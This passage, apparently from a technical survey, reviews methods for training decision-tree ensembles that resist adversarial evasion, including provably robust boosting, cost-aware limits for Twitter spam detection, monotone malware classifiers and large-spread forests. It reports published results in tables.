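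An attacker may still be able to send a point to several branches of the same tree, so a split can lower the loss of points that the attacker would send to another leaf anyway, while raising it for others. TREANT solves this by constraining later leaf values. Andriushchenko and Hein prune the finished tree from the leaves upward and keep only the branches that lower the bound for the whole tree. In the extreme case, pruning leaves a single stump, which always lowers the bound if it improves on having no stump.

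Every new tree therefore lowers the upper bound on the training loss under attack, even when the learner multiplies the tree by a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1. The bound is convex in the leaf values, so if adding the whole tree lowers it, adding a fraction of the tree does too. The guarantee covers only the training data. For new inputs, the defender has to compute the certified accuracy, which takes one pass over the leaves per input.

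The worst-case training time grows with $n^2$, compared with $n\log n$ for XGBoost. For problems with more than two classes, the learner trains one ensemble per class to separate that class from the others. It bounds each ensemble's loss separately, which allows the attacker to use a different change against each one.

### How accurate the boosted models were

Andriushchenko and Hein tested trees of depth 4 on eight two-class problems and trees of depth up to 30 on the ten-class image sets. Adversarial accuracy is exact and comes from the integer program, while certified accuracy comes from the sum of each tree's separate worst case. All figures are percentages.

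| Data set | ε | Clean, ordinary | Clean, robust | Adversarial, ordinary | Adversarial, robust | Certified, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 19.0 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3 | 72.7 | 44.8 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 96.6 | 93.1 | 62.4 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| MNIST, 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 10.4 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
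| Fashion-MNIST, sandals vs. sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3 | 96.4 | 0.2 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| Traffic signs, 100 vs. roadworks | 8/255 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Traffic signs, 30 vs. 70 | 8/255 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.3 | – | 97.3 | – | 87.5 | 84.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 0.1 | – | 85.8 | – | 76.8 | 74.1 |

The certified accuracy is almost the same as the exact one, even though the bound was loose in the stump example, and training seems to be the reason. The bound is loose only if the attacker can reach leaves in different trees that contradict each other, and a learner that minimises the bound avoids thresholds within the attacker's reach. On the diabetes data, ordinary boosted trees of depth 8 had an adversarial accuracy of 16.9%, but the bound could certify only 8.4%. For robust trees of the same depth, both figures were 64.3%. On the 2s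 and 6s, the ordinary model placed its thresholds close to 0 and 1, while the robust model placed almost all of its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 can't move them across thresholds in that range.

The bound also makes it much faster to check a trained model. Checking the ten-digit model on the whole test set took 5.5 days with the integer program and 4.6 seconds with the bound. The bound understated the adversarial accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

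Results on tabular data are weaker than those on images. The 64.3% on diabetes is no better than always predicting the more common class, which contains about 65% of the people in that data set. Andriushchenko and Hein also chose smaller radii than Chen and colleagues for diabetes and cod-rna, so that robust models could have nearly the same clean accuracy as ordinary ones. On cod-rna, Chen and colleagues trained with a radius of 0.2, eight times as large.

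Andriushchenko and Hein's models had a higher adversarial accuracy than those of Chen and colleagues on all ten data sets. The margin was 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points on the two-class problems, where both methods used trees of depth 4. It was 19 points on MNIST and 42 on Fashion-MNIST, but there they compared their trees of depth up to 30 with existing models of depth 8. They also tried a version of adversarial boosting with an L∞ attack, which did worse than training on the bound on every two-class problem. On the traffic signs for 100 and roadworks, adversarial boosting also did worse than ordinary training (91.6% against 94.0%).

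For stumps, exact training had little advantage over training on the bound. Its adversarial accuracy was higher on three of eight data sets and lower on four, and the difference was never more than 2.2 points. Exact training also took about four times as long. Deeper trees usually did better than stumps. On the 2s and 6s, for example, exactly trained stumps reached 90.8% and trees reached 96.2%.

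The model for all ten digits was competitive with the convolutional neural networks of 2019 that had provable guarantees. Its adversarial accuracy of 87.5% lay between the certified accuracies of two such networks, 80.7% and 92.0%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the trees classified 41.5% of images correctly and 25.3% under attack, while the best network reached 49.5% and 32.0%. Andriushchenko and Hein took these results as a sign that robust training restricted the networks too much. They did not recommend trees for images, and noted that shifting the traffic signs by a few pixels would ruin their models' accuracy.

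### When the features share one budget

The calculation for stumps depends on the L∞ box. Under L1 or L2, changing one feature reduces how much the attacker can change the others. Suppose three stumps test three different features, and crossing their thresholds requires changes of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05 and lowers the score by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, the attacker can cross all three. With an L1 radius of 0.1, the attacker can either make the most damaging change, lowering the score by 0.8, or make the other two, lowering it by 1.0.

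This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used it to prove that exact verification of boosted stumps is NP-complete for every norm between L0 and L∞. Under L0 the problem is easy, because every changed feature uses the same amount of the attacker's budget and the attacker picks the features with the largest drops.

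For the other norms, Wang and colleagues compute a bound with dynamic programming, as is standard for knapsack problems. They divide the attacker's budget into small steps, go through the features one by one, and record the lowest score the attacker could have reached for each amount spent so far. Rounding favours the attacker, so the result is never higher than the true minimum. On five data sets with 20 stumps each, the share of inputs that this method couldn't prove safe under L1 was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact share, and the method ran 40 to 120 times faster than the integer program.

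Training follows the same steps as before. The learner computes the table for all features except the one under test, then takes the worse of two cases, one for each side of the new threshold the attacker can choose. The resulting loss is again convex in the two leaf values.

Under L1 and L2, changing an input to reach a node in a tree uses up part of its perturbation budget. Suppose the radius is 0.5 and an input must move by 0.3 on one feature to enter a node. It has 0.2 left under L1 and $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.3^2} = 0.4$ under L2, whereas under L∞ it can still change every other feature by 0.5. Wang and colleagues test each feature only once on a path to keep this calculation simple. They also found that the radius has to start small and grow during training, because otherwise the first stumps allow too much change and later ones can't make up for it.

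They compared L1 training with Andriushchenko and Hein's L∞ training on ensembles of 20 or 40 stumps, and used the integer program to compute adversarial accuracy under L1. All figures are percentages.

| Data set | L1 radius | Clean, L∞ training | Clean, L1 training | Adversarial, L∞ training | Adversarial, L1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 1.0 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 0.7 | 64.2 |
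| diabetes | 0.05 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals vs. sneakers | 0.5 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 43.0 | 67.8 |
| MNIST, 1 vs. 5 | 1.0 | 98.7 | 95.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 1.0 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 55.8 | 66.5 |

L1 training helps mainly when its radius is larger than the L∞ radius. A change with a total size of 0.1 can't alter any single feature by more than 0.1, so a model that resists every L∞ change of 0.1 also resists every L1 change of that size. On the shoe images, with both radii at 0.1, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other. The large gain on breast-cancer only raises accuracy under attack to about that of a constant prediction, although the model's clean accuracy is far higher.

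The results for trees were poor. With five trees of depth 5, L1 training on the shoe images gave a clean accuracy of 81.3% and a certified accuracy of 34.8% at a radius of 0.5. The two classes are equally common, so a constant prediction would do better under attack, as did the stumps in the table. One likely reason is that the bound for trees adds up separate worst cases, which under L1 gives the attacker the full budget for every tree. The small number of trees may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues cut the image sets to 5,000 training examples for L1 and 1,000 for L2 to save time.

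The later *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) derives its guarantees from how stumps respond to randomised inputs. It also adapts gradient boosting so that each new stump predicts the difference between the target label and what the current ensemble can certify.

### Counting errors instead of smoothing them

Guo and colleagues aimed to keep the guarantee and bring the training time back to $n\log n$. Their single-tree learner, Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees (FPRDT), minimises the same 0-1 loss under attack as ROCT, but grows the tree greedily.

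The difficulty is that a split changes one leaf, but a point's error depends on every leaf it can reach. The learner therefore keeps a counter $E_i$ for each point, the number of wrong leaves within the attacker's reach. When it considers splitting a leaf, it subtracts that leaf's own contribution from the counter. If anything remains, the point can still reach a wrong leaf elsewhere, so no split here can rescue it. Let $K_i$ be 1 for such a point and 0 otherwise, and let $e_{il}$ and $e_{ir}$ be 1 if the point can reach the new left or right leaf and that leaf has the wrong label. The loss after the split is

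$$\sum_i \max(e_{il},\ e_{ir},\ K_i).$$

The learner tries the same three thresholds per point as GROOT. It sorts them once for each feature and updates its counts as it moves from one threshold to the next, so each threshold takes constant time. Sorting dominates the running time, which therefore grows as $n\log n$ per feature.

In the earlier example of overlapping classes on a line, the benign points are at 1, 2, 3 and 5, the malicious points are at 2.5, 4.8 and 8, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The tree starts as a single benign leaf, which misclassifies the three malicious points. Splitting at 3.5 leaves two errors, at 2.5 and 5. By the matching argument, no classifier can make fewer than two errors, so the learner accepts no further split.

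The learner accepts a split only if it reduces the number of errors, so it can reject useful splits. Suppose a node holds 80 benign and 20 malicious points, and a split sends 50 benign points to the left and the rest to the right. Both leaves still predict "benign", so the number of errors stays at 20 and the learner rejects the split. An ordinary learner would accept it, because the Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24, and might separate the remaining classes with the next split. Guo and colleagues chose the 0-1 loss because a smooth loss would take time proportional to $n$ at every threshold, and because minimising a smooth loss under attack need not minimise the number of errors under attack.

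They tested single trees on 18 data sets with 351 to 15,170 points, using five rounds of five-fold cross-validation. They scaled the features to the range from −1 to 1 and used radii from 0.01 to 0.4, so the largest radius is a fifth of a feature's range. The average adversarial accuracy was 0.780 for FPRDT, 0.750 for a tree trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method, 0.734 for ROCT (which had 30 minutes per tree), and 0.723 for GROOT. TREANT finished on only five data sets within the 12-hour limit.

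FPRDT's advantage over GROOT is largest on images. On two classes of CIFAR-10, FPRDT reached 0.688 and GROOT 0.485. On small tabular data sets, the two were usually within two percentage points of each other. FPRDT was clearly ahead on two, a banknote data set (0.658 against 0.541) and one that Guo and colleagues label Japan3v4 (0.667 against 0.583). On wine, FPRDT scored 0.636 and GROOT 0.637, about what a constant prediction scores. The comparison with ROCT is weak evidence about optimal trees, because ROCT's trees were limited to depth 4 and FPRDT's had no depth limit.

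### A bound for AdaBoost

Guo and colleagues also used their trees for boosting. AdaBoost, the original boosting algorithm, gives every training point a weight and raises it when the latest tree misclassifies the point. In the robust version, PRAdaBoost, a tree counts as wrong on a point if the attacker can make it wrong. Let $e_t$ be the weighted share of such points in round $t$. The new tree gets the vote

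$$\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-e_t}{e_t},$$

and the algorithm multiplies a point's weight by $e^{\alpha_t}$ if the attacker can fool the tree on it and by $e^{-\alpha_t}$ otherwise. The weights bound the exponential loss under attack by treating each tree's worst case separately, just as Andriushchenko and Hein do.

The share of training points on which an attacker can fool the finished ensemble is then at most

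$$\exp\Big(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\tfrac{1}{2}-e_t\big)^2\Big).$$

If every tree has a weighted error under attack of 0.4, the bound is 0.135 after 100 rounds and 0.007 after 250. This error is hard to maintain when points of different classes have overlapping perturbation sets, because every tree fails on at least one point in each such pair. If boosting shifts all the weight evenly onto these pairs, $e_t$ can't fall below one half, and the bound stops improving. The algorithm ends when $e_t$ exceeds one half. The theorem is therefore consistent with the cap from the conflict graph, but it gives only a weak guarantee on data with much overlap.

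Guo and colleagues report that PRAdaBoost had significantly higher adversarial accuracy than the methods without guarantees, and accuracy comparable to that of Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting in less time. As they added trees, its adversarial error on the training data fell steadily, while the error of the methods without guarantees sometimes rose.

### Regression and other losses in XGBoost

All of these methods are for classification, and they rely on a loss that always falls as the score for the correct class rises. In regression, a prediction can be too high or too low, so an attacker can try to push it in either direction. Suppose the true value is 3.0, and the attacker can move the current ensemble's prediction anywhere between 2.5 and 3.2. The worst error is 0.5, at the low end. If a new tree adds 0.3 everywhere, the range becomes 2.8 to 3.5, and the worst error is still 0.5, but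 now at the high end. Adding 0.15 instead reduces the worst error to 0.35. A robust learner for regression therefore has to track both ends of the range.

In *Learning Robust XGBoost Ensembles for Regression Tasks*, Sharma, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) extended robust boosting to any differentiable loss within XGBoost. They derive a formula for an upper bound on the loss under attack that the learner can compute in constant time, so evaluating a robust split takes about as long as evaluating an ordinary one. The four-case heuristic is similarly fast but gives no such bound.

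Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 19 regression data sets from a common benchmark for tabular data, and extended the usual regression metrics to measure robustness. One way to do this is to replace each prediction with the worst one the attacker can cause before averaging the squared errors. At a radius of 0.05, their ensembles were up to 44% more robust than the best earlier method and up to 113% more robust than ordinary XGBoost, though typical gains were smaller. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so the 113% figure probably compares two scores as a ratio. In that case, the ordinary model's score would be about 2.1 times as bad on the most favourable data set.

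## Training against attackers whose changes differ in cost and direction

Most of the methods so far assume an attacker who can shift every feature by the same share of its range, up or down. But a spammer can add hashtags to a post for free and buy a new domain name cheaply, while a new server costs considerably more. Some changes are also easy in only one direction. For example, anyone can strip a digital signature from a malicious program, but hardly anyone can add a valid one from Microsoft.

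A box with one radius for all features therefore misleads the learner in two ways. If the box is too small for a cheap feature, the learner relies on thresholds that the attacker can easily cross. If it is too large for an expensive one, the learner gives up thresholds that were safe. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, draw an example with four points. Training against an equal box gives a split that should get 75% right under attack, but it gets only 50% right against the realistic attacker. A learner that knows the real limits finds a split that classifies all four points correctly, with or without an attack. (The first author is Yizheng Chen, not the Hongge Chen of the four-case method.)

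### From costs to limits for each feature

A defender first sorts every possible change into four classes of cost: negligible, low, medium and high. Raising a feature and lowering it count as separate changes. Money is one consideration. Others are whether the change would break the attack, as removing the mining code from a cryptocurrency-mining page would, and whether it would draw attention. Each class then gets a limit, and the cheaper the class, the larger the limit. If $l_j$ is the limit for lowering feature $j$ and $h_j$ the limit for raising it, the learner assumes that the attacker can reach any value in

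$$[x_j - l_j,\ x_j + h_j].$$

GROOT accepts limits of the same form. Chen, Wang and colleagues add a procedure for deriving these limits from knowledge of the attacker's business.

Suppose a feature is hard to lower but very easy to raise, so an attacker can lower it by at most 0.03 and raise it by at most 0.09. For a threshold at 0.50, the ambiguity set runs from 0.41 to 0.53, three times as far to the left of the threshold as to the right.

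The limits can also depend on the point. For example, the defender can specify that benign inputs never move, or that an attacker can only raise a feature once the model is very confident that the input is malicious. Chen, Wang and colleagues claim that their constraints are as expressive as TREANT's rewriting rules, but this seems too strong because TREANT's attacker has one budget for all features, whereas a box limits each feature separately. Their paper leaves a total budget to future work.

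### Scoring a split under the limits

For each candidate threshold, the learner first places the points that the attacker cannot move across it. It then goes through the remaining points, called the ambiguity set, one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split's score worse. This works for both Gini impurity in a random forest and the gain in boosting, because the learner only has to recompute the score for two placements of each point.

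In the earlier example where the four cases miss the worst impurity, each side has five benign and two malicious points that can't move, and four other malicious points can go to either side. The greedy procedure places these four alternately right and left, so each side gets two. This gives the true worst impurity of 0.4938, while the four cases give 0.4618.

The procedure can also miss the worst attack, because it never moves a point after placing it. On four data sets, it found a more damaging attack than the four cases did for 88% to 99.7% of candidate splits, but on one of them, ijcnn1, it found a less damaging attack for 8.6%. It is also slower, because the learner passes over the ambiguity set at every threshold instead of keeping a few running sums.

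To test the scoring separately from the costs, Chen, Wang and colleagues first trained with equal boxes. Their models' exact mean L∞ distortion averaged 1.25 times that of the four-case method for boosted trees and 1.7 times for random forests. For the boosted trees, they tuned their own radius (0.035 on cod-rna) but took the four-case method's radius from the original paper (0.2), so part of that gain may come from tuning. The largest gain for forests was on ijcnn1, where the distortion doubled from 0.054 to 0.111, but the model was not more useful because it rarely predicted the smaller class. Its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 90.5% for always predicting the larger class.

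### The Twitter spam study

The main test uses a detector for spam links on Twitter, trained on 70% of a dataset from an earlier study with 186,526 malicious and 236,146 benign examples. A spam link usually sends the user through a chain of redirects to a landing page with the harmful content, and most of the 25 features describe this chain and the servers behind it. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged the cost of each change themselves.

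| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains per landing-page server | high | negligible | Spreading pages out requires more servers at hosts that tolerate abuse |
| Servers per landing page | low | high | Requires more servers of the same kind |
| Distance covered by the redirects | high | negligible | Spammers can't choose where their machines are |
| Domains in the redirect chain | low | negligible | Fewer domains make the campaign easier to block |
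| Hashtags | negligible | low | Heavy use looks suspicious |
| Tweets from the account | negligible | medium | Very active accounts stand out |

They trained 19 boosted models with different limits and tested them with the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, adapted to find the cheapest successful attack instead of the smallest one. In the first version of the attack, a unit of change costs 1 if it is negligible-cost, 2 if low-cost and 4 if medium-cost, and the attacker can't make high-cost changes. Features run from 0 to 1, so increasing distance by 0.04 (negligible-cost) and hashtags by 0.03 (low-cost) costs $0.04 + 2\times0.03 = 0.10$. In the second version, medium-cost and high-cost changes both cost 3 per unit.

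The table compares three of the 19 models with ordinary training and with the four-case method. The limits are in the order negligible, low, medium, high.

| Model | Limits | Clean accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Evasion cost, high-cost changes impossible | Evasion cost, all changes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 99.4% | 99.7% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Four cases | 0.03 for all | 96.6% | 81.8% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
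| Four cases | 0.05 for all | 94.5% | 79.1% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Four cases | 0.1 for all | 91.9% | 69.3% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| M1 | 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.2% | 96.1% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| M2 | 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.5% | 79.5% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| M6 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 97.8% | 91.6% | 0.104 | 0.090 |

Evading M2 costs 10.6 times as much as evading the ordinary model, the highest ratio that any of the 19 models reached under the set of costs it was trained for. Cost here is a weighted share of the features' ranges, not money. When 1% of benign links are falsely flagged, the ordinary model misses 0.3% of the spam and M2 misses about 20%. M6 is a better compromise, with almost the same evasion cost and 8% of the spam missed.

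M6 beats the four-case model with a radius of 0.03 on every measure in the table, which supports training with costs. But M6 also uses greedy scoring, and the study has no model that combines greedy scoring with an equal box on these data, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the cost estimates. The four-case models with larger radii are harder to evade than M2 and M6 by either cost measure, but their clean accuracy is lower. Larger limits did not always help the cost-aware models. When Chen, Wang and colleagues scaled M2's limits up by a factor of 2.7, the evasion cost fell from 0.106 to 0.034 and clean accuracy fell to 93.9%.

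The same limits apply to benign links. Holding the benign points still, which the method permits, might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### If the cost estimates are wrong

Nobody has directly tested what happens when a defender puts a feature in the wrong class. Chen, Wang and colleagues came closest by scoring every model under four sets of attack costs, including the three it wasn't trained for. The exact weights seem to matter little, because a model trained for the third set was the hardest of the 19 to evade under the first, third and fourth sets, and tied for hardest under the second. But all four sets put the same changes in the same classes and differ only in the weights.

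The assumption that some changes are impossible matters much more. M1 has a limit of 0 for high-cost changes, so its learner treats thresholds on those features as safe. Its evasion cost falls from 0.099 to 0.051 when the attacker can make such changes. The second version also lowers the cost of medium-cost changes by a quarter, but that could reduce the evasion cost only to about 0.074. The rest of the fall must come from the features that the learner assumed could not change. M6 allows for a change of 0.03 in those features, and its evasion cost falls only from 0.104 to 0.090. Allowing for small changes that are supposedly impossible therefore seems to add protection with little downside, at least on this data set.

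### Scores that can only rise

Malware authors often evade detection by adding harmless material to a file. Removing material is riskier for them, because the program may stop working. A defender can exploit this by training a monotone model, whose score never falls when any feature rises. Let $F$ be such a model and $\tau$ its detection threshold, and suppose it detects $x$. If the attacker only adds content, the new file $x'$ has $x'_j \ge x_j$ for every feature $j$, so

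$$F(x') \ge F(x) \ge \tau,$$

and the model still detects the file. The argument has no radius, covers files that nobody has seen yet, and needs no solver.

A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so the learner can constrain each tree separately. At every split, it requires the right child, which receives the larger feature values, to have at least as high a value as the left child. Later splits can still break monotonicity. Suppose a split gives 0.1 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and a later split on another feature divides the left side into −0.2 and 0.7. If a file in the 0.7 leaf moves to the right side because its first feature increases, its score drops to 0.5. The learner can prevent this by keeping every later value on the left at or below the midpoint, 0.3, and every later value on the right at or above it.

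The drawback is that a monotonic model cannot treat any feature as evidence that a file is harmless. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained and tested such a model on more than a million executables. It detected 62% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an unrestricted classifier, which would have detected about 71% if the drop is relative or 75% if it is in percentage points. Microsoft credits this work in its explanation of monotonic models, which it presents as a defense against attackers who add clean features to malware.

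In a recent rerun on Android apps, *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) found a larger trade-off. They trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them every month with labels for 400 new apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The features record which of 10,000 strings, such as permissions and function calls, occur in an app. The strongest attacker knows the model and adds up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps, each time choosing the piece that lowers the score most. The table shows results for the tree-based detectors. In the last column, the attacker alters every malicious app, and the altered apps also enter the monthly updates.

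| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that then evades | F1, every malicious app altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 38.3% | 100% | 7.5% |
| LightGBM | 38.1% | 100% | 9.1% |
| LSE-Forest | 24.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% |

LSE-Forest, a defense against norm-bounded attacks, did worse than the ordinary forest. It lost as much clean performance as the monotone model but gained no protection, because it defends against small changes to every feature, and adding code to an app is a different kind of change.

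The monotone trees lose more than a third of LightGBM's F1. Herzog and colleagues trace much of the problem to the fixed list of 10,000 strings. By their count, for 32% of the malware, any monotone model must score some benign app at least as high as the malicious one. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 strings and to 3% with all strings. Their own detector, a neural network that reads every string and has a monotone final layer, reached an F1 of 38.4% and also resisted every attack. A longer list raised the monotone trees' F1 too, but by only about four points.

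These results cover only attackers who add features. Herzog and colleagues leave attackers who remove or disguise malicious features without breaking the program as an open problem.

The features must also be ones that added content can't lower. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), common choices such as histograms fail this condition. For example, if 100 of a file's 1,000 instructions are suspicious, adding 1,000 harmless ones cuts the suspicious share from 10% to 5% but leaves the count at 100. The paper also proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotone one applied to suitably processed features. The robust classifier's own verdict can serve as such a feature, since no allowed change can turn it from malicious to benign. This doesn't give defenders a way to find good features, so the paper proposes ERDALT, a framework that learns the processing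 together with the monotone classifier.

### Properties that hold for every input

Monotonicity doesn't help with features that the attacker can freely move in both directions, such as the number of tweets from an account. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, extended the idea to other guarantees. Adversarial accuracy can fall when attackers start producing new kinds of input, whereas a global property holds for every possible input. They define five main ones:

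- Monotonicity means that the score only rises, or only falls, as a given feature rises.
- Stability means that changing one cheap feature to any value moves the score by at most a constant $c$.
- High confidence means that if the model is at least 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing a cheap feature can't make it benign.
- Redundancy means that the attacker has to change cheap features from several groups at once to overturn such a confident prediction.
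- Small neighbourhood means that if no feature changes by more than $\epsilon$ standard deviations, the score changes by at most $c\,\epsilon$.

For the high-confidence property, the learner limits how far changing a low-cost feature can lower the score. A probability of 98% corresponds to a score of $\ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89$, so the prediction is safe if the drop never exceeds 3.89.

Training repeats the following steps:

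1. XGBoost adds a tree to the model, and the program rewrites each leaf as a rule, such as "if the page uses WebAssembly and has fewer than two worker threads, add 0.4".
2. An integer program looks for any two inputs that violate a property. If no such pair exists, the solver has proved the property and the next round of boosting can start.
3. Otherwise, the program turns the pair into a constraint on the rules' values. For example, if a page with one worker thread scores higher than the same page with three, the values that apply to the first page must add up to no more than those that apply to the second.
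4. The program replaces the hard thresholds with smooth ones, retrains by gradient descent under all constraints so far, restores the hard thresholds, and returns to step 2.

Each constraint covers all inputs that trigger the same rules, so it eliminates a whole class of violations. The procedure always ends, but it can end without a model if the constraints contradict each other.

Chen, Liao and colleagues tested it on pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency (4,000 examples), Twitter spam accounts (40,000) and the Twitter spam links from the study above. For the accounts, they collected prices from 6,125 offers on an underground forum. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost \$1,598 on average, while those with longer names cost \$298. Prices also rose with the number of followers, so the researchers required the spam score to fall as followers increase, which means a spammer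 has to pay for a lower score.

| Model | Accounts: spam detected | Accounts: false positives | Links: spam detected | Links: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 87.0% | 2.3% | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| XGBoost with monotone constraints | 86.7% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Repair loop, monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 3.5% |
| Repair loop, stability | 86.0% | 2.1% | 92.9% | 3.3% |
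| Repair loop, high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 5.4% |
| Repair loop, redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% | – | – |
| Repair loop, small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.8% |
| Repair loop, all five | 81.6% | 2.4% | – | – |

XGBoost's own monotone constraints barely reduced performance here, unlike in the malware results. They covered only six of the 15 account features and seven of the 25 link features, and the model could still use the other features as evidence that an account or link was harmless. When monotonicity was the only property required, the repair loop did worse than XGBoost's constraints.

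The loop is more useful for the other properties. A model of the same size without the features that attackers can easily change detected only 79.9% of the spam links. The high-confidence model kept those features and detected 97.6%, although its false positive rate was more than three times that of ordinary XGBoost.

Some of the guarantees are weak because Chen, Liao and colleagues chose loose constants. On the Twitter data, the stability property allows the score to change by 8 when one low-cost feature changes, so an account that the model rates 98% likely to be spam could drop to under 2%. The high-confidence property is stricter, but on the same data it covers only changes to one low-cost feature at a time. Redundancy extends it only to changes within one group of features, so a spammer who changes both the number of tweets and the share of tweets with links falls outside the guarantee.

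Training took a median of 25 minutes for the mining pages, 29 hours for the accounts and three days for the links, compared with about one minute for ordinary XGBoost. These models were small, with at most ten rounds of boosting and trees of depth 5. The solver has to search over all possible pairs of inputs after every repair, so a model with hundreds of trees would probably take far longer.

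## Ensembles restricted so that their robustness can be checked quickly

Exact verification is NP-complete for arbitrary tree ensembles, but a defender can train one that is easy to check. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues call this verifiable learning in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023). Ordinary ensembles are hard to check because fooling one tree can require raising a feature while fooling another requires lowering it, so they train forests that avoid this conflict.

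### Thresholds that lie far apart

An ensemble is large-spread for a radius $\epsilon$ if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Thresholds within one tree can be arbitrarily close together.

To push $x_j$ across a threshold $v$, the attacker has to start within $\epsilon$ of it, and the same holds for a threshold $v'$ in another tree. If both were possible for the same input, then

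$$|v - v'| \le |v - x_j| + |x_j - v'| \le 2\epsilon,$$

which the condition rules out. For any given input, the attacker can therefore use each feature against at most one tree.

For example, suppose three trees split on the same feature, at thresholds 10, 12 and 17, and the attacker can change its value by up to 2. If the value is 11, the attacker can cross 10 by lowering it or 12 by raising it, but not both, so those two thresholds are too close. The thresholds 12 and 17 are far enough apart because no value lets the attacker choose between them. From 14 the attacker can cross only 12, from 16 only 17, and from 15 neither.

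In a large-spread ensemble, the changes that fool individual trees affect different features, so an attacker can add them together to fool all of those trees at once, as long as the total change stays within the size limit.

### Checking a vote

In the 2023 method, an odd number $m$ of trees each cast one vote. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class, which is zero if the tree is already wrong. It sorts these changes by size and combines the $(m+1)/2$ smallest, since that many wrong votes decide the result. The combined size is the sum of their sizes under L1, the square root of the sum of their squares under L2, and the largest of them under L∞. The prediction is robust exactly when the combined size is larger than the radius.

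Suppose an ensemble has five trees. The smallest changes that fool four of them are 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, and no allowed change fools the fifth. The attacker needs to fool three trees. The three smallest changes have a combined size of 0.11 under L1, 0.07 under L2 and 0.06 under L∞, so with a radius of 0.1 the prediction is safe only under L1.

For $N$ nodes in total, the check takes $O(N + m\log m)$ time per input, and it is exact for every norm. Ordinary boosted stumps are hard to check under L1 and L2 because of a knapsack problem. That problem doesn't arise here because all votes count the same, so the best trees to attack are always those whose votes take the smallest perturbations to change.

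### Training a large-spread forest

One might hope to train a big forest and keep only trees that satisfy the condition. Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding such a subset of a given size is NP-hard. In their tests it was also useless, because any two trees from an ordinary forest already violated the condition. Different trees tend to reuse the same important features at the same thresholds. Their program, LSE, therefore also moves thresholds:

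1. Train an ordinary forest with two to six times as many trees as needed, and pick one tree at random.
2. Find the remaining tree with the fewest features that conflict with the trees already chosen.
3. For every pair of thresholds that are too close, move the lower one down and the higher one up by a random amount of about $\epsilon$. Repeat until no conflicts remain or a limit on the number of passes runs out.
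4. Keep the new tree if all conflicts are gone, and otherwise discard it. Go back to step 2 until the forest is large enough.

The program doesn't refit the leaves after moving a threshold, so some training points end up in leaves whose labels the learner chose without counting those points. It can also run out of candidate trees and fail. Trees that share no features can't conflict, so a user can make failure less likely by dividing the features into up to six groups, training a smaller forest on each, and merging the forests.

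The condition becomes very restrictive as the radius grows. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, at most five trees can test it when $\epsilon = 0.1$, and at most 34 when $\epsilon = 0.015$. Calzavara and colleagues used radii no larger than 0.015, which is about four of the 255 steps between black and white in a grey-scale image.

The table shows their results for forests of 101 trees with depth up to 6, at the largest radius for each data set. REWEMA is a malware data set with 6,271 files. Some results are ranges because Silva, the verifier for ordinary forests, could not decide every input within one second.

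| Data set | ε | Clean, ordinary | Clean, large-spread | Adversarial, ordinary | Adversarial, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts vs. dresses | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
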